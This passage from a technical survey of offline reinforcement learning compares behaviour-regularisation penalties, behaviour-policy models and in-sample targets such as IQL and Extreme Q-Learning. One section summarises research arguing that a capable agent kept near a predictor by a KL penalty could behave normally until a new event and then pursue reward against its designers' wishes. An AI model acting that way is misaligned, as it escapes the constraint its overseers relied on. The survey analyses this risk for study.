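and its target uses the best policy in the set. Raising $\epsilon$ excludes more unreliable values but may also exclude the best policy, and their error bound contains a term for each effect. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the set would handle both of the example states well.

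The practical algorithm does not use this set, because $\pi_b$ is unknown. Instead it limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the policy and the behaviour policy. Given a set $X$ of actions sampled from one and a set $Y$ sampled from the other, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y),$$

where $\bar{k}(X,Y)$ is the average of $k(x,y)$ over all pairs with $x$ in $X$ and $y$ in $Y$. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two actions are, for instance $e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 with distance. The estimate is small when the two sets of samples are as similar to each other as they are to themselves. BEAR trains the policy to maximise its Q-value while keeping the average MMD over the dataset's states below 0.05. For the target, it draws several actions from the policy and takes the highest value.

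With unlimited samples, MMD measures the difference between distributions, not supports. Kumar and colleagues argue that a handful of samples is too few to determine a distribution's shape, so matching the samples mostly means covering the same range. In simulations with fewer than about ten samples, samples from a uniform distribution over a Gaussian's range had a slightly lower MMD from the Gaussian's samples than a second set of Gaussian samples did. In training, 4 samples worked a little better than 10.

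This argument works for actions spread around one centre, but not for the better action, which has only a 5% probability. If we draw four samples from the behaviour policy, all four will be the ordinary action 81% of the time. The estimate is then the same for the better action as for an unseen action equally far from the ordinary one. Unless the two actions are close together, BEAR discourages the better action much as a distribution constraint would.

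### What each divergence penalises

The KL divergence used so far, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_b)$, averages over the learned policy's actions, so it penalises taking actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. Always taking an action that the behaviour policy takes 5% of the time gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.05) = 3.0$. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) states in its first proposition that any finite limit on this divergence keeps the policy within the support, but a policy within the support can have an arbitrarily large divergence.

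The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b, \pi)$, averages over the behaviour policy's actions and penalises a policy for giving them low probability. Behaviour cloning minimises it by maximising the probability of the recorded actions. A policy that always takes the 5% action now has an infinite penalty, because it never takes the ordinary one. But if a policy gives 10% of its probability to an unseen action and otherwise copies the data, the penalty is only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$.

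The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability to an unseen action close to the recorded ones therefore adds little to it, while moving probability to a recorded action far from most of the others adds a lot. Zhang, So and colleagues prove that any positive limit on this distance, however small, still allows some policies to leave the support. Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, see the distance as advantageous because it takes the similarity of actions into account and stays finite when the supports do not overlap.

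An example from *BRAC+* shows how these measures differ. The behaviour policy over a single action coordinate has two peaks, one at −2 with 30% of the probability and a standard deviation of 0.3, and one at 2 with 70% and a standard deviation of 0.5. The data therefore contain almost nothing near 0. The learned policy is a narrow Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the table gives the penalties for three positions of this policy. The last three columns treat each peak and the policy as single points and use a width of 10 for both kernels, similar to the values in BEAR.

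| Centre of the policy | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_b)$ | MMD², Laplacian kernel | MMD², Gaussian kernel | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (smaller peak) | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.075 | 11.2 |
| 0 (gap) | 8.9 | 0.22 | 0.007 | 4.0 |
| 2 (larger peak) | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 4.8 |

Only the KL divergence heavily penalises the gap. Zhang and colleagues write that the Gaussian with the lowest MMD is centred near zero. With the weights they give, this is roughly right for a wide Gaussian kernel, for which the MMD is lowest at about 0.8, also between the peaks. With the Laplacian kernel they plotted, the MMD should be lowest at the larger peak. Even then, MMD penalises the gap less than the smaller peak, which contains 30% of the data, so their objection to MMD holds.

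Mean squared distance is also smallest at 0.8. For a policy that always takes one action, it equals the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. For Gaussian policies of fixed width, it ranks policies the same way as the reverse KL divergence, so behaviour cloning with such a policy would place its mean in the gap.

ReBRAC penalises the squared distance from the one recorded action, so it also penalises other supported actions. If the data contain an ordinary action at 0 in 95% of transitions and a better action at 1 in the other 5%, a policy that takes the better action receives an average penalty of 0.95, against 0.05 for one that takes the ordinary action. In the target, this penalty lowers the value of reaching a state where the policy chooses a good but less common action.

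### Does the choice matter in practice?

Kumar and colleagues tested their argument for support matching by replacing MMD with a KL constraint in BEAR. On data from half-trained policies, the KL version did well for HalfCheetah, but its values tended to diverge for Hopper and Walker2d. Even after they tuned the constraint's weight extensively, the KL version did worse than MMD on those two tasks.

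Wu and colleagues found no such difference. They compared MMD, the Wasserstein distance and two estimates of the KL divergence, and none was consistently better, with or without the value penalty. They also briefly tried relaxed divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. In their experience, reusing MMD's settings for KL makes KL look worse than it is.

They also give a reason to doubt that BEAR owes its results to a support constraint. With the recommended limit of 0.05, the penalty weight kept rising throughout training, which means the policy almost never satisfied the limit. BEAR was in effect applying a large MMD penalty, and a fixed weight worked slightly better. BCQ did clearly worse than a KL value penalty in these experiments, the reverse of the Atari result, although they tuned only BCQ's policy learning rate and $\Phi$.

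Wu and colleagues' comparison is more convincing for data like theirs, because it covers more datasets and tunes each divergence separately. But their data may barely test the distinction. They conjecture that noise in the behaviour policy mostly varies the states visited, not the actions taken in any one state. A random agent, for example, soon falls over and then takes its odd actions in states that a trained agent never visits. If the actions in each state cluster around a single centre, every divergence in the table above rises as the policy moves away from it, so they all push the policy in similar directions. Wu and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more in small state spaces, where the same state comes up many times.

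The experiments in *BRAC+* partly support this. On four D4RL datasets that don't mix data from two policies of different skill, KL performed about as well as MMD or slightly better. On the medium-expert datasets for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which mix data from two such policies, MMD failed to beat behaviour cloning, while KL did far better. The appendix gives KL thresholds for each dataset but none specific to MMD, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

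How the learner computes a divergence can matter as much as which divergence it uses. Omura and colleagues compared two policy penalties based on the Wasserstein distance. One estimated the distance by training a second network against the policy, as Wu and colleagues did. The other learned how far to move each recorded action and penalised the squared length of the move. Both methods learned values in the same way. Across nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the first averaged about 54 and the second 79. On AntMaze, they averaged 41 and 64.

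### When the variety of actions differs between states

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, argue that real data often have the structure for which a single penalty weight fails. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them bad. A learner should copy the drivers closely at the light but choose selectively among their ways of merging.

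Singh and colleagues give the example of a maze with narrow corridors and wide rooms. In the corridors, the behaviour policy nearly always moves towards the goal. In the rooms, it wanders because there is little risk of hitting a wall. Two methods that act as distribution constraints got stuck in the rooms when the constraint was strong and hit the corridor walls when it was weak. Their own method, ReDS, reached the goal 80% of the time.

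ReDS modifies conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the learned values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions, including bad actions that are common in the data. ReDS trains an extra distribution that concentrates on recorded actions with low estimated values, and lowers the values of those actions too. The policy can then choose a rarer good action over a common bad one, while ReDS still penalises actions outside the support.

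The researchers built four AntMaze datasets, using a medium and a large maze. In the "noisy" sets, the behaviour policy acts more randomly in some parts of the maze than in others, and in the "biased" sets it favours different routes in different places. To check that these data differ from the standard ones, they measured the standard deviation, across states, of the divergence between a trained policy and the behaviour policy. It was 18 for the noisy data, 9 for the biased data and 2 for the original D4RL mazes. The success rates were as follows.

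| Dataset | BEAR | CQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 0 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium, biased | 0 | 73 | 74 |
| Large, noisy | 0 | 42 | 53 |
| Large, biased | 0 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS gains most where the variety of actions differs most between states, as expected from the argument, but it shows no average gain on the biased data. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because each dataset had only three runs and the results use the best checkpoint from each. BEAR's scores of zero show that a method's motivation is a poor predictor of its performance here. The low figure for the original mazes also fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture, although their own data came from other tasks.

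### Tests from 2026

*DexDICE* (2026) isolates the drawback of a distribution constraint in a related problem, imitation learning from a safe dataset and a high-performing one. The problems are small enough to solve exactly. Over 50 random seeds, a distribution constraint towards the safe data made the policy reproduce that data's poor behaviour, while a support constraint still allowed high returns. Because the solutions are exact, the experiment excludes the errors at rare actions that a distribution constraint might prevent.

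Wang (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets*, tries to avoid choosing between support and distribution constraints by adapting the divergence to the dataset, because staying close to a mixture of good and bad behaviour policies can be too conservative.

The largest recent test is in *ReFORM*, which builds the support constraint into the policy. A generative model learns to turn noise sampled from a ball into actions like those in the dataset. A second network then selects noise to maximise the Q-value, but only from within that ball. Every action is therefore one the generative model could have produced, and there is no penalty weight to tune.

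Zhang, So and colleagues compared ReFORM on 40 OGBench tasks with several methods, including FQL, which uses a similar generative model and a policy penalty based on the Wasserstein distance. They ran FQL with a weight tuned on clean expert data, and with weights ten times larger and ten times smaller. ReFORM had the best overall results on both clean and noisy data with one set of hyperparameters. FQL with the tuned weight did much worse on the noisy data than on the clean data. On the noisy data, the largest weight constrained the policy too much, while the smallest came second to ReFORM. Much of ReFORM's advantage may be that it needs no retuning when the data change.

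ReFORM's guarantee also concerns the model's support, which can be larger than the data's. The model maps the ball to actions continuously, so it cannot produce two separate clusters without also producing some actions between them. In the two-peaked example, its support would include the gap, and the policy could move there if values in the gap were overestimated. ReFORM learned more slowly than the penalised methods when the data came from experts, because nothing in its objective favours the actions the expert usually takes.

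## Estimating the behaviour policy

Most behaviour penalties depend on a model of the data because a dataset records actions but not their probabilities. MMD and ReBRAC's squared distance are exceptions. A KL penalty, for example, needs $\log \pi_b(a'\mid s')$ at the policy's own action, which may not appear in the data, so the learner must estimate it with a fitted model. ReFORM's guarantee also depends on a model of the data.

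Estimating the behaviour policy also involves extrapolation, though a milder kind than estimating Q-values. Probabilities, unlike Q-values, must add up to 1, so a model that gives most of its probability to recorded actions has little left for the rest.

### What a cloned Gaussian gets wrong

The simplest model is a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the state. Maximum likelihood fitting matches these to the mean and variance of the recorded actions. In the two-peaked example from *BRAC+*, with 30% of the data around −2 and 70% around 2, the fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.89. The fitted density at 0 is about a thousand times the true density there, and higher than the fitted density at either peak.

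The table shows the effect on the KL penalty for a narrow policy with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Centre of the policy | KL from the true behaviour policy | KL from the cloned Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (smaller peak) | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 0 (gap) | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 (larger peak) | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The gap should have by far the largest penalty, but it now has the smallest. In a regularised target, this error inflates the estimated value of states where the policy picks actions absent from the data.

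A Gaussian also has positive density everywhere, so the regularised target again includes the values of unsupported actions. For example, if actions can range from −1 to 1 and the recorded ones are spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the fitted standard deviation is 0.46. Moving the policy's centre from 0 to 1 then adds only $1/(2 \times 0.46^2) = 2.3$ to the divergence. With $\alpha = 1$, an overestimate of 3 at the boundary outweighs that penalty.

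Very narrow data cause the opposite problem. If the fitted standard deviation is 0.01, a shift of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 50, even if it is harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that training with a KL constraint on such data had trouble converging from a random starting policy, so they start from the policy closest to the behaviour model.

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several models of the behaviour policy on a two-dimensional mixture with four peaks. The single Gaussian had its highest density in the empty centre. A variational autoencoder found all four peaks but also produced actions outside them. A diffusion model with 50 steps sampled well, but the usual bound on its density hardly separated the peaks. Only a flow model did well at both sampling and density estimation. However, two dimensions is an easy case compared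 with the Adroit hand, which has 24 degrees of freedom.

### Variational autoencoders and a bound on the divergence

A conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a latent variable $z$ from a standard Gaussian $p(z)$, and its decoder turns $s$ and $z$ into a Gaussian over actions, $p(a\mid s,z)$. Different values of $z$ can lead to different peaks. The density of an action is an average over all $z$, which has no closed form. The VAE's encoder, $q(z\mid s,a)$, estimates which $z$ produced an action, and this gives a lower bound:

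$$\log \pi_b(a\mid s) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(a\mid s,z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid s,a), p(z)).$$

Since the divergence of the policy from the model contains $-\log \pi_b$, a lower bound on the log-density becomes an upper bound on the divergence. In *BRAC+*, Zhang and colleagues use

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_b) \le \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\, z\sim q}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, p(\cdot\mid s,z)) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid s,a), p(z))\big].$$

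Both terms compare Gaussians and have exact formulas, so the estimate is less noisy than one that averages sampled log-probabilities. The derivation makes a small error in treating the last step as an equality, because the right-hand side draws $z$ for one action and then evaluates the decoder at others. The result is still a valid upper bound because the KL divergence is convex, but it is looser than the claimed equality implies.

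The bound exceeds the true divergence by at least the error in the encoder's estimate of $z$. Zhang and colleagues argue that this error is constant for a fixed dataset and a trained VAE, and that the constraint's threshold can absorb it. But the error depends on the policy's actions, which change during training, and the encoder was trained only on recorded actions. If its estimates get worse away from the data, the bound penalises unseen actions more than it should. This is safer than penalising them too little, though it could discourage a good rare action.

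*BRAC+* averages 55.6 on the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with about 30 for the two BRAC variants. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the bound, but their method also penalises the slope of the Q-function, and they did not test it with a sampled KL estimate in place of the bound. They also use the bound only to constrain the policy, so the experiment does not test its use in a target value.

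### BDPO: a penalty along the denoising path

BDPO, the diffusion method of Gao and colleagues, puts its penalty in the target. It first trains a diffusion model on the dataset to imitate the behaviour policy, then starts the learned policy as a copy of that model. Both generate an action $a^0$ from a random vector $a^N$ in $N$ denoising steps. Each step samples from a Gaussian with a learned mean $\mu_n$ and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_n$.

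The probability of a particular path is a product of Gaussians, so the divergence between the two path distributions is a sum over steps. Since the steps have equal variances, each term is simple:

$$\ell_n = \frac{\lVert \mu_n^{\pi}(a^n) - \mu_n^{b}(a^n)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_n^2}.$$

Here $\mu_n^{\pi}$ is the policy's mean and $\mu_n^{b}$ is the behaviour model's mean. If the two means differ by 0.1 at each of five steps and $\sigma_n$ is 0.2, each step adds 0.125 to the penalty, for a total of 0.625 before multiplying by $\alpha$. The starting vectors add nothing because both models draw them from the same distribution.

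Penalising paths gives the same best policy as penalising actions. The divergence between paths equals the divergence between final actions plus the average divergence between the paths that lead to each action. This average is never negative, so the path penalty is at least as large as the ordinary KL penalty. No policy therefore has a higher value under the path penalty than under the ordinary one, and the best possible value under the path penalty is at most $\alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[e^{Q(a)/\alpha}]$.

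We can reach this limit by multiplying the probability of each path under the behaviour model by $e^{Q(a^0)/\alpha}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The final actions then follow $\pi_\alpha$, the best policy under the ordinary penalty. Paths that end at the same action get the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change and the second part of the divergence is zero. Both problems therefore have the same best policy and state value, and their Bellman operators have the same fixed point.

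This proof requires the starting noise to be independent of the final action and the reweighted steps to be Gaussian. Both are good approximations when there are many small steps, but BDPO uses only five on D4RL. The equivalence also holds only at the optimum. During training, a policy could match the behaviour model's actions exactly and still incur a penalty because it reaches them by different paths.

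The sum enters the target where the ordinary divergence would:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\bar{Q}(s',a^0) - \alpha\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(a^n)\Big].$$

To compute the target, the learner generates a whole path at $s'$, evaluates the resulting action and subtracts the penalties along the path. In practice, it uses ten Q-networks and takes the mean of their estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which makes the target more pessimistic.

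Training the policy is harder, because a change in an early step affects every later one. Differentiating through the whole path is slow, and the randomness in the path makes the gradients noisy. BDPO avoids this by learning values at two levels. The upper level is the Q-function, which looks ahead over steps in the environment. The lower level stays within a single state and estimates the value of a half-finished action:

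$$V_0(a^0) = Q(s,a^0), \qquad V_n(a^n) = -\alpha\,\ell_n(a^n) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(a^{n-1})\big].$$

Each denoising step can then be trained against the value of the next step, and the computation needed for a policy update does not grow with the number of steps.

*Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon et al., 2026) uses a similar two-level design for a flow policy but leaves the penalty out of both levels. A half-finished action then has the Q-value of the action it will become, and the Bellman target is the ordinary one. Q-Flow beats earlier methods on OGBench by 10.6 points on average, so the two-level design can work well without a value penalty.

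### Results and tests of BDPO

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, BDPO averages 94.7. The next-best method in the comparison, another diffusion actor-critic called DAC, averages 92.9. On six AntMaze datasets, BDPO averages 83.7 and the next-best method, IDQL, averages 79.1. Scores on one of the large mazes had a standard deviation of 15 over five runs, so the AntMaze lead is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out ReBRAC. BDPO's biggest locomotion lead is on the medium HalfCheetah data, where it scores 69.9 and DAC 59.1, but ReBRAC's much simpler policy had already scored 65.3 there.

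Gao and colleagues tested the policy class by substituting Gaussian and deterministic policies and retuning the penalty weight for each. The simpler policies learned faster but often ended with lower scores. For the Gaussian version, computing the KL divergence exactly worked better than estimating it from samples, which supports Zhang and colleagues' concern about noise.

They also varied the penalty weight. Smaller weights generally gave better scores, but a very small one hurt performance on the medium Walker2d data. Adjusting the weight during training made the penalty fluctuate, so they kept the weight fixed. The same weight applies to both the policy and the target, and they never removed the penalty from the target alone, so the results support the whole method but don't show how much the regularised target contributes.

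On synthetic two-dimensional data, where the correct answer is known, BDPO's samples closely matched the theoretical optimum. Those tests used 50 denoising steps.

### FAN: one evaluation of a flow model

A flow model turns noise into an action by following a velocity field $v(s,t,x)$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Generating an action usually takes about ten evaluations of the field. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAN, a method whose penalty needs only one evaluation.

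FAN's policy maps a noise vector $\varepsilon$ directly to an action $\pi(s,\varepsilon)$. A straight line from the noise to that action has the constant velocity $\pi(s,\varepsilon)-\varepsilon$. The penalty picks a random point on the line and compares this velocity with the behaviour flow's velocity there:

$$\big\lVert \pi(s,\varepsilon)-\varepsilon - v(s,t,x_t)\big\rVert^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,\pi(s,\varepsilon).$$

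FAN adds this penalty to the policy's loss and subtracts it from the next-state value in the target, with a separate weight for each.

Lee and colleagues prove that the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the policy and the behaviour model is at most $e^{2L}$ times the average penalty. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the velocity field limits how much the velocity can differ between nearby points. The proof compares the straight line and the behaviour flow starting from the same noise vector. The distance between them grows no faster than the velocity mismatch plus $L$ times the current distance, so an early mismatch can grow by a factor of up to $e^L$ by $t=1$, which becomes $e^{2L}$ when the distance is squared.

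Lee and colleagues note that neural networks always have some finite $L$, which is enough for the theorem. But the bound may be useless in practice, especially for data with separate peaks. A flow can increase the distance between two noise vectors by a factor of at most $e^L$. If two vectors 0.01 apart must end at the peaks at −2 and 2, then $e^L$ is at least 400 and $e^{2L}$ at least 160,000. With a penalty of 0.01, the upper bound on the squared distance would then be at least 1,600, while the squared distance between the peaks is only 16.

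The penalty can also be positive for a policy that copies the data perfectly. Suppose the recorded actions are −1 and 1, equally often. The behaviour flow sends positive noise to 1 and negative noise to −1, and a policy can do the same in a single step. But at $t=0$ the flow's velocity points towards the average action, 0, and only later turns towards −1 or 1. The policy's straight path doesn't match this curved one, so its average penalty is about a third. FAN's penalty therefore lacks the KL penalty's guarantee that the regularised optimum is at least as good as the behaviour policy. When included in the target, it lowers the value of states where the recorded actions vary, as ReBRAC's penalty does.

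FAN scored within 5% of the best method in seven of nine groups of D4RL and OGBench tasks, and trained at least five times faster than earlier methods that learn a distribution of returns. It is unclear how much the value penalty helped. Lee and colleagues included zero among the five or six weights they tried for it, and chose a nonzero weight in 22 of 25 settings, but random choice would give about 20 or 21. Their ablation compares FAN's penalty with other kinds but never simply removes it from the target. FAN's target also uses an estimate near the upper end of its critic's range of values, which raises the target while the penalty lowers it.

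### Density weights and limited movement

Chae and colleagues use a flow model's density to decide which actions to penalise. They compute an action's density under the model by tracing the action back to its noise vector and tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses space along the way. They then give the action a weight $w$ that is zero above a density threshold and rises to 1 as the density falls to zero. Their method adds $\lambda\, w\, Q(s,a)$ to the critic's loss for the policy's actions and does not change the Bellman target.

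For a table of values, minimising the combined loss gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{w\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},$$

where $y(s,a)$ is the expected target. In the three-action example, with a threshold of 1% and a policy that takes C 26% of the time, C's value falls $117\lambda$ below its target, while A and B are unaffected. This separates rare actions from common ones much more sharply than a KL penalty does, but it relies heavily on the density estimate. If the model had given C a density above the threshold, the method would have left its value at 40.

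*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no explicit penalty. Its method draws five actions from a behaviour model and moves them a few small steps in the direction that raises their Q-values. The target averages the Q-values of the moved actions. With no steps, the agent picks the best of several actions drawn from the model, and more steps let it move further from the data. BCQ's bounded shifts work similarly.

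Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the MMD between the original and moved actions, which grows with the number of steps, the step size and the steepness of the value function. A Q-function that extrapolates badly can be very steep, which loosens the bound. They also show that the moved actions can leave the behaviour policy's support, which they consider an advantage because better actions may lie outside it. This is also a risk, since the target uses the values of those actions in full.

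On OGBench, the method scores 70 on stacking two cubes and 75 on the smaller button puzzle, where FQL scores 29 and 30. On the giant ant maze, it scores 3, while ReBRAC scores 26. The method replaces the penalty weight with the number of training steps, which also needs tuning because the best value differs between tasks.

### Reference policies that are known exactly

When developers fine-tune a language model, they often penalise its divergence from the model they started with. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token. The base model outputs the probability of every token, so the learner can compute the KL penalty exactly, without density estimation.

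If the reward comes only at the end of the text and there is no discounting, the regularised values have a particularly simple form. Each token leads to a known next state, so $Q(s,a)$ equals the value of the extended text. Substituting this into the formula for the state value, one token after another, gives

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\alpha}\mid s\big],$$

where $R$ is the final reward and the base model writes the rest of the text. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, for a reward of 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the value is 0.77, which is almost certain success minus a penalty of about 0.23. The learner can estimate this from complete answers by the base model, without any bootstrapping.

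Zhou, Wang and colleagues build on this in *Q♯* (2025), which learns the regularised Q-function and uses it to steer the base model. On mathematical reasoning, it outperformed earlier value-based methods while staying closer to the base model. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), Brown, Wells and colleagues train token-level values for summarisation and dialogue. Their method optimised the penalised reward about as well as PPO, the standard policy-gradient algorithm.

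Xu and colleagues also applied their method to language models, moving a continuous representation of the response towards higher reward. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, its outputs beat the reference summaries 68.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best of several samples. The method has no KL penalty and needs no bootstrapping for language, so the results provide little evidence about regularised targets.

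A known reference policy may still differ from the policy that produced the data, as in the dialogue experiments of Jaques and colleagues. A penalty towards such a reference can be computed exactly, but it may favour replies that are not in the dataset.

### Closeness to a predictor of behaviour

A base model is a learned predictor of human writing. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a policy kept close to such a predictor may still behave differently from the people it predicts.

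Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a person never takes action C, but a predictor trained on finite data gives it a probability of 0.001. The person's divergence from the predictor is 0.001. A policy that takes C 1% of the time and otherwise copies the predictor has a divergence of 0.014 from it. Both divergences are small, but the policy's divergence from the person is infinite. The same applies to any behaviour model with tails, including a cloned Gaussian.

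Their main argument concerns situations absent from the training data. They assume an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable policy the person might be following and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that the person acts normally until some new event and then does whatever earns the most reward. Before the event, this hypothesis predicts exactly the same behaviour as the true one, so the data cannot count against it.

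If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 30 extra bits, the strange hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-30}$ of the true one's weight. If the true hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the predictor gives any later sequence of actions at least about $2^{-30}$ times the probability that the strange hypothesis gives it. An agent that follows the strange hypothesis therefore has a total divergence of at most about $30 \ln 2 = 20.8$, however many steps it acts for, so the penalty per step becomes negligible over a long run.

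The argument requires an agent capable enough to find such a behaviour and bring about the new event, and a reward that differs from what its designers want. The penalty must also be small enough relative to the reward that the agent will accept a one-off penalty of about 20.8. Today's networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though they acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

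One proposed remedy is a more cautious predictor, which gives an action substantial probability only if all the plausible explanations of the person's behaviour do. An action that only one strange hypothesis supports would then receive a very large penalty. This is a theoretical alternative, and an ideal version would be impossible to compute.

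## Targets computed only from actions in the data

A learner can sometimes do without a model of the behaviour policy. With a KL penalty, the best regularised value of a state is, as derived earlier,

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\big].$$

The expectation is over the behaviour policy's actions, and the recorded actions are samples from that policy. So the learner can estimate $V$ from the dataset without a density model or Q-values for actions missing from the data. A target computed this way is called an in-sample target.

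If the data for $s'$ in the three-action example contain 140 records of A, 60 of B and none of C, the target with $\alpha = 5$ is 9.62, as in the earlier calculation where the behaviour policy never takes C. If one of the A records were instead a C with a value of 40, the target would be 14.18. In-sample targets therefore exclude unseen actions but not rare ones. However, a recorded C has its own training target, which should pull its value away from 40 and towards what followed it in that one record.

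### Extreme Q-Learning

With continuous states, the data rarely contain two actions for the same state, so the learner cannot compute the average separately for each state. It can instead train a network $V(s)$ by regression, using a loss that is smallest when $V(s)$ equals the KL value.

Let $h$ be the estimate for one state and $x$ the Q-value of a recorded action there. The formula for $V$ rearranges to $\mathbb{E}[e^{(x-h)/\alpha}] = 1$, so the loss needs a slope in $h$ that averages to zero at exactly that point. The slope $(1 - e^{(x-h)/\alpha})/\alpha$ does so, and integrating it gives

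$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(x-h)/\alpha} - (x-h)/\alpha - 1\big].$$

This loss is convex, so it has only one minimum. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) derive it differently in *Extreme Q-Learning*, by assuming that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which often describes the maximum of many samples. In online training, they found skewed errors that fitted a Gumbel distribution well on two tasks and less well on a third. The method doesn't depend on this assumption, because the minimum is the same whatever the distribution of the errors. The method alternates between fitting $V$ with the Gumbel loss and fitting $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error.

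The exponential makes training unstable. Suppose $V$ is currently 12 and $\alpha$ is 1. A recorded action with a Q-value of 10 pushes $V$ down with a gradient of magnitude 0.86, while one with a Q-value of 20 pushes it up with a gradient of magnitude 2,980, so a single overestimate can outweigh thousands of ordinary records. With $\alpha = 5$, the second gradient would shrink to about 0.8, but the target would also be closer to the value of the behaviour policy.

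Garg and colleagues clip large inputs to the loss and divide each batch's loss by the largest exponential in that batch. In their code, an action whose value is too far above $V$ has no effect on the update, because the gradient through a clipped input is zero. The division also reduces the influence of the batches with the highest values. Both measures therefore tend to pull $V$ below the exact KL value. Some AntMaze runs still diverged when $\alpha$ was below 1. Larger batches and layer normalisation in the value network helped.

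*Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) proposes replacing the exponential in the Gumbel loss with the first few terms of its series. Stopping at the squared term gives ordinary squared error, which estimates the average Q-value. Each further term moves the minimum closer to the KL value but makes the loss steeper.

### Implicit Q-learning

An earlier method avoids exponentials in the value loss. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit $V$ with an asymmetric squared error,

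$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the action is worse than $V$ and 0 otherwise. The value that minimises the average loss is the $\tau$-expectile of the Q-values. At $\tau = 0.5$, it is the mean. At $\tau = 0.9$, errors for actions better than $V$ count nine times as much as errors for worse ones.

Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that $V$ is a weighted average of the Q-values. The weights are the behaviour probabilities, multiplied by $\tau$ for actions with Q-values above $V$ and by $1-\tau$ for those with Q-values below it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) therefore evaluates an implied policy that takes the better recorded actions more often than the behaviour policy does, without representing that implied policy. At $\tau = 0.9$, it can take an action at most nine times as often. With exact Q-values,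 $V$ is the implied policy's ordinary value, with no penalty subtracted.

The table gives the expectile for two earlier examples. The first is the state in which an action worth 12 has a probability of 5% and the alternative is worth 10. The second is the three-action state.

| $\tau$ | Better action at 5% | Three actions, C valued at 40 | Three actions, C valued at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.10 | 10.63 | 10.59 |
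| 0.7 | 10.22 | 11.05 | 10.99 |
| 0.9 | 10.64 | 11.66 | 11.59 |
| 0.99 | 11.68 | 13.25 | 11.95 |
| 1 (limit) | 12 | 40 | 12 |

At $\tau = 0.9$, the error at C raises the state value by only 0.08, compared with 1.50 under a KL penalty with $\alpha = 5$. An outlier's effect on an expectile grows in proportion to its distance from $V$, while its effect on the KL value grows exponentially. But with $\tau = 0.9$, the good 5% action also raises $V$ less than a third of the way from 10 to 12.

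Kostrikov and colleagues proved that $V$ approaches the highest supported Q-value as $\tau$ approaches 1, but they used $\tau = 0.7$ for locomotion and $0.9$ for AntMaze because larger values make the optimisation harder. When $\tau$ is close to 1, the few actions with Q-values above $V$ get nearly all the weight, so the estimate depends on very little data. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high $\tau$ cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

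IQL takes the expectile only over actions. If it used a single Q-network and took the expectile of the whole target, it would overvalue actions that occasionally have lucky outcomes. The earlier action that gives a reward of 100 one time in fifty has an expected value of 2, but the 0.9-expectile of its rewards is 15.5. IQL instead fits $Q$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the random outcomes, and then takes the expectile of those averages across actions.

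### One-step methods and a small maze

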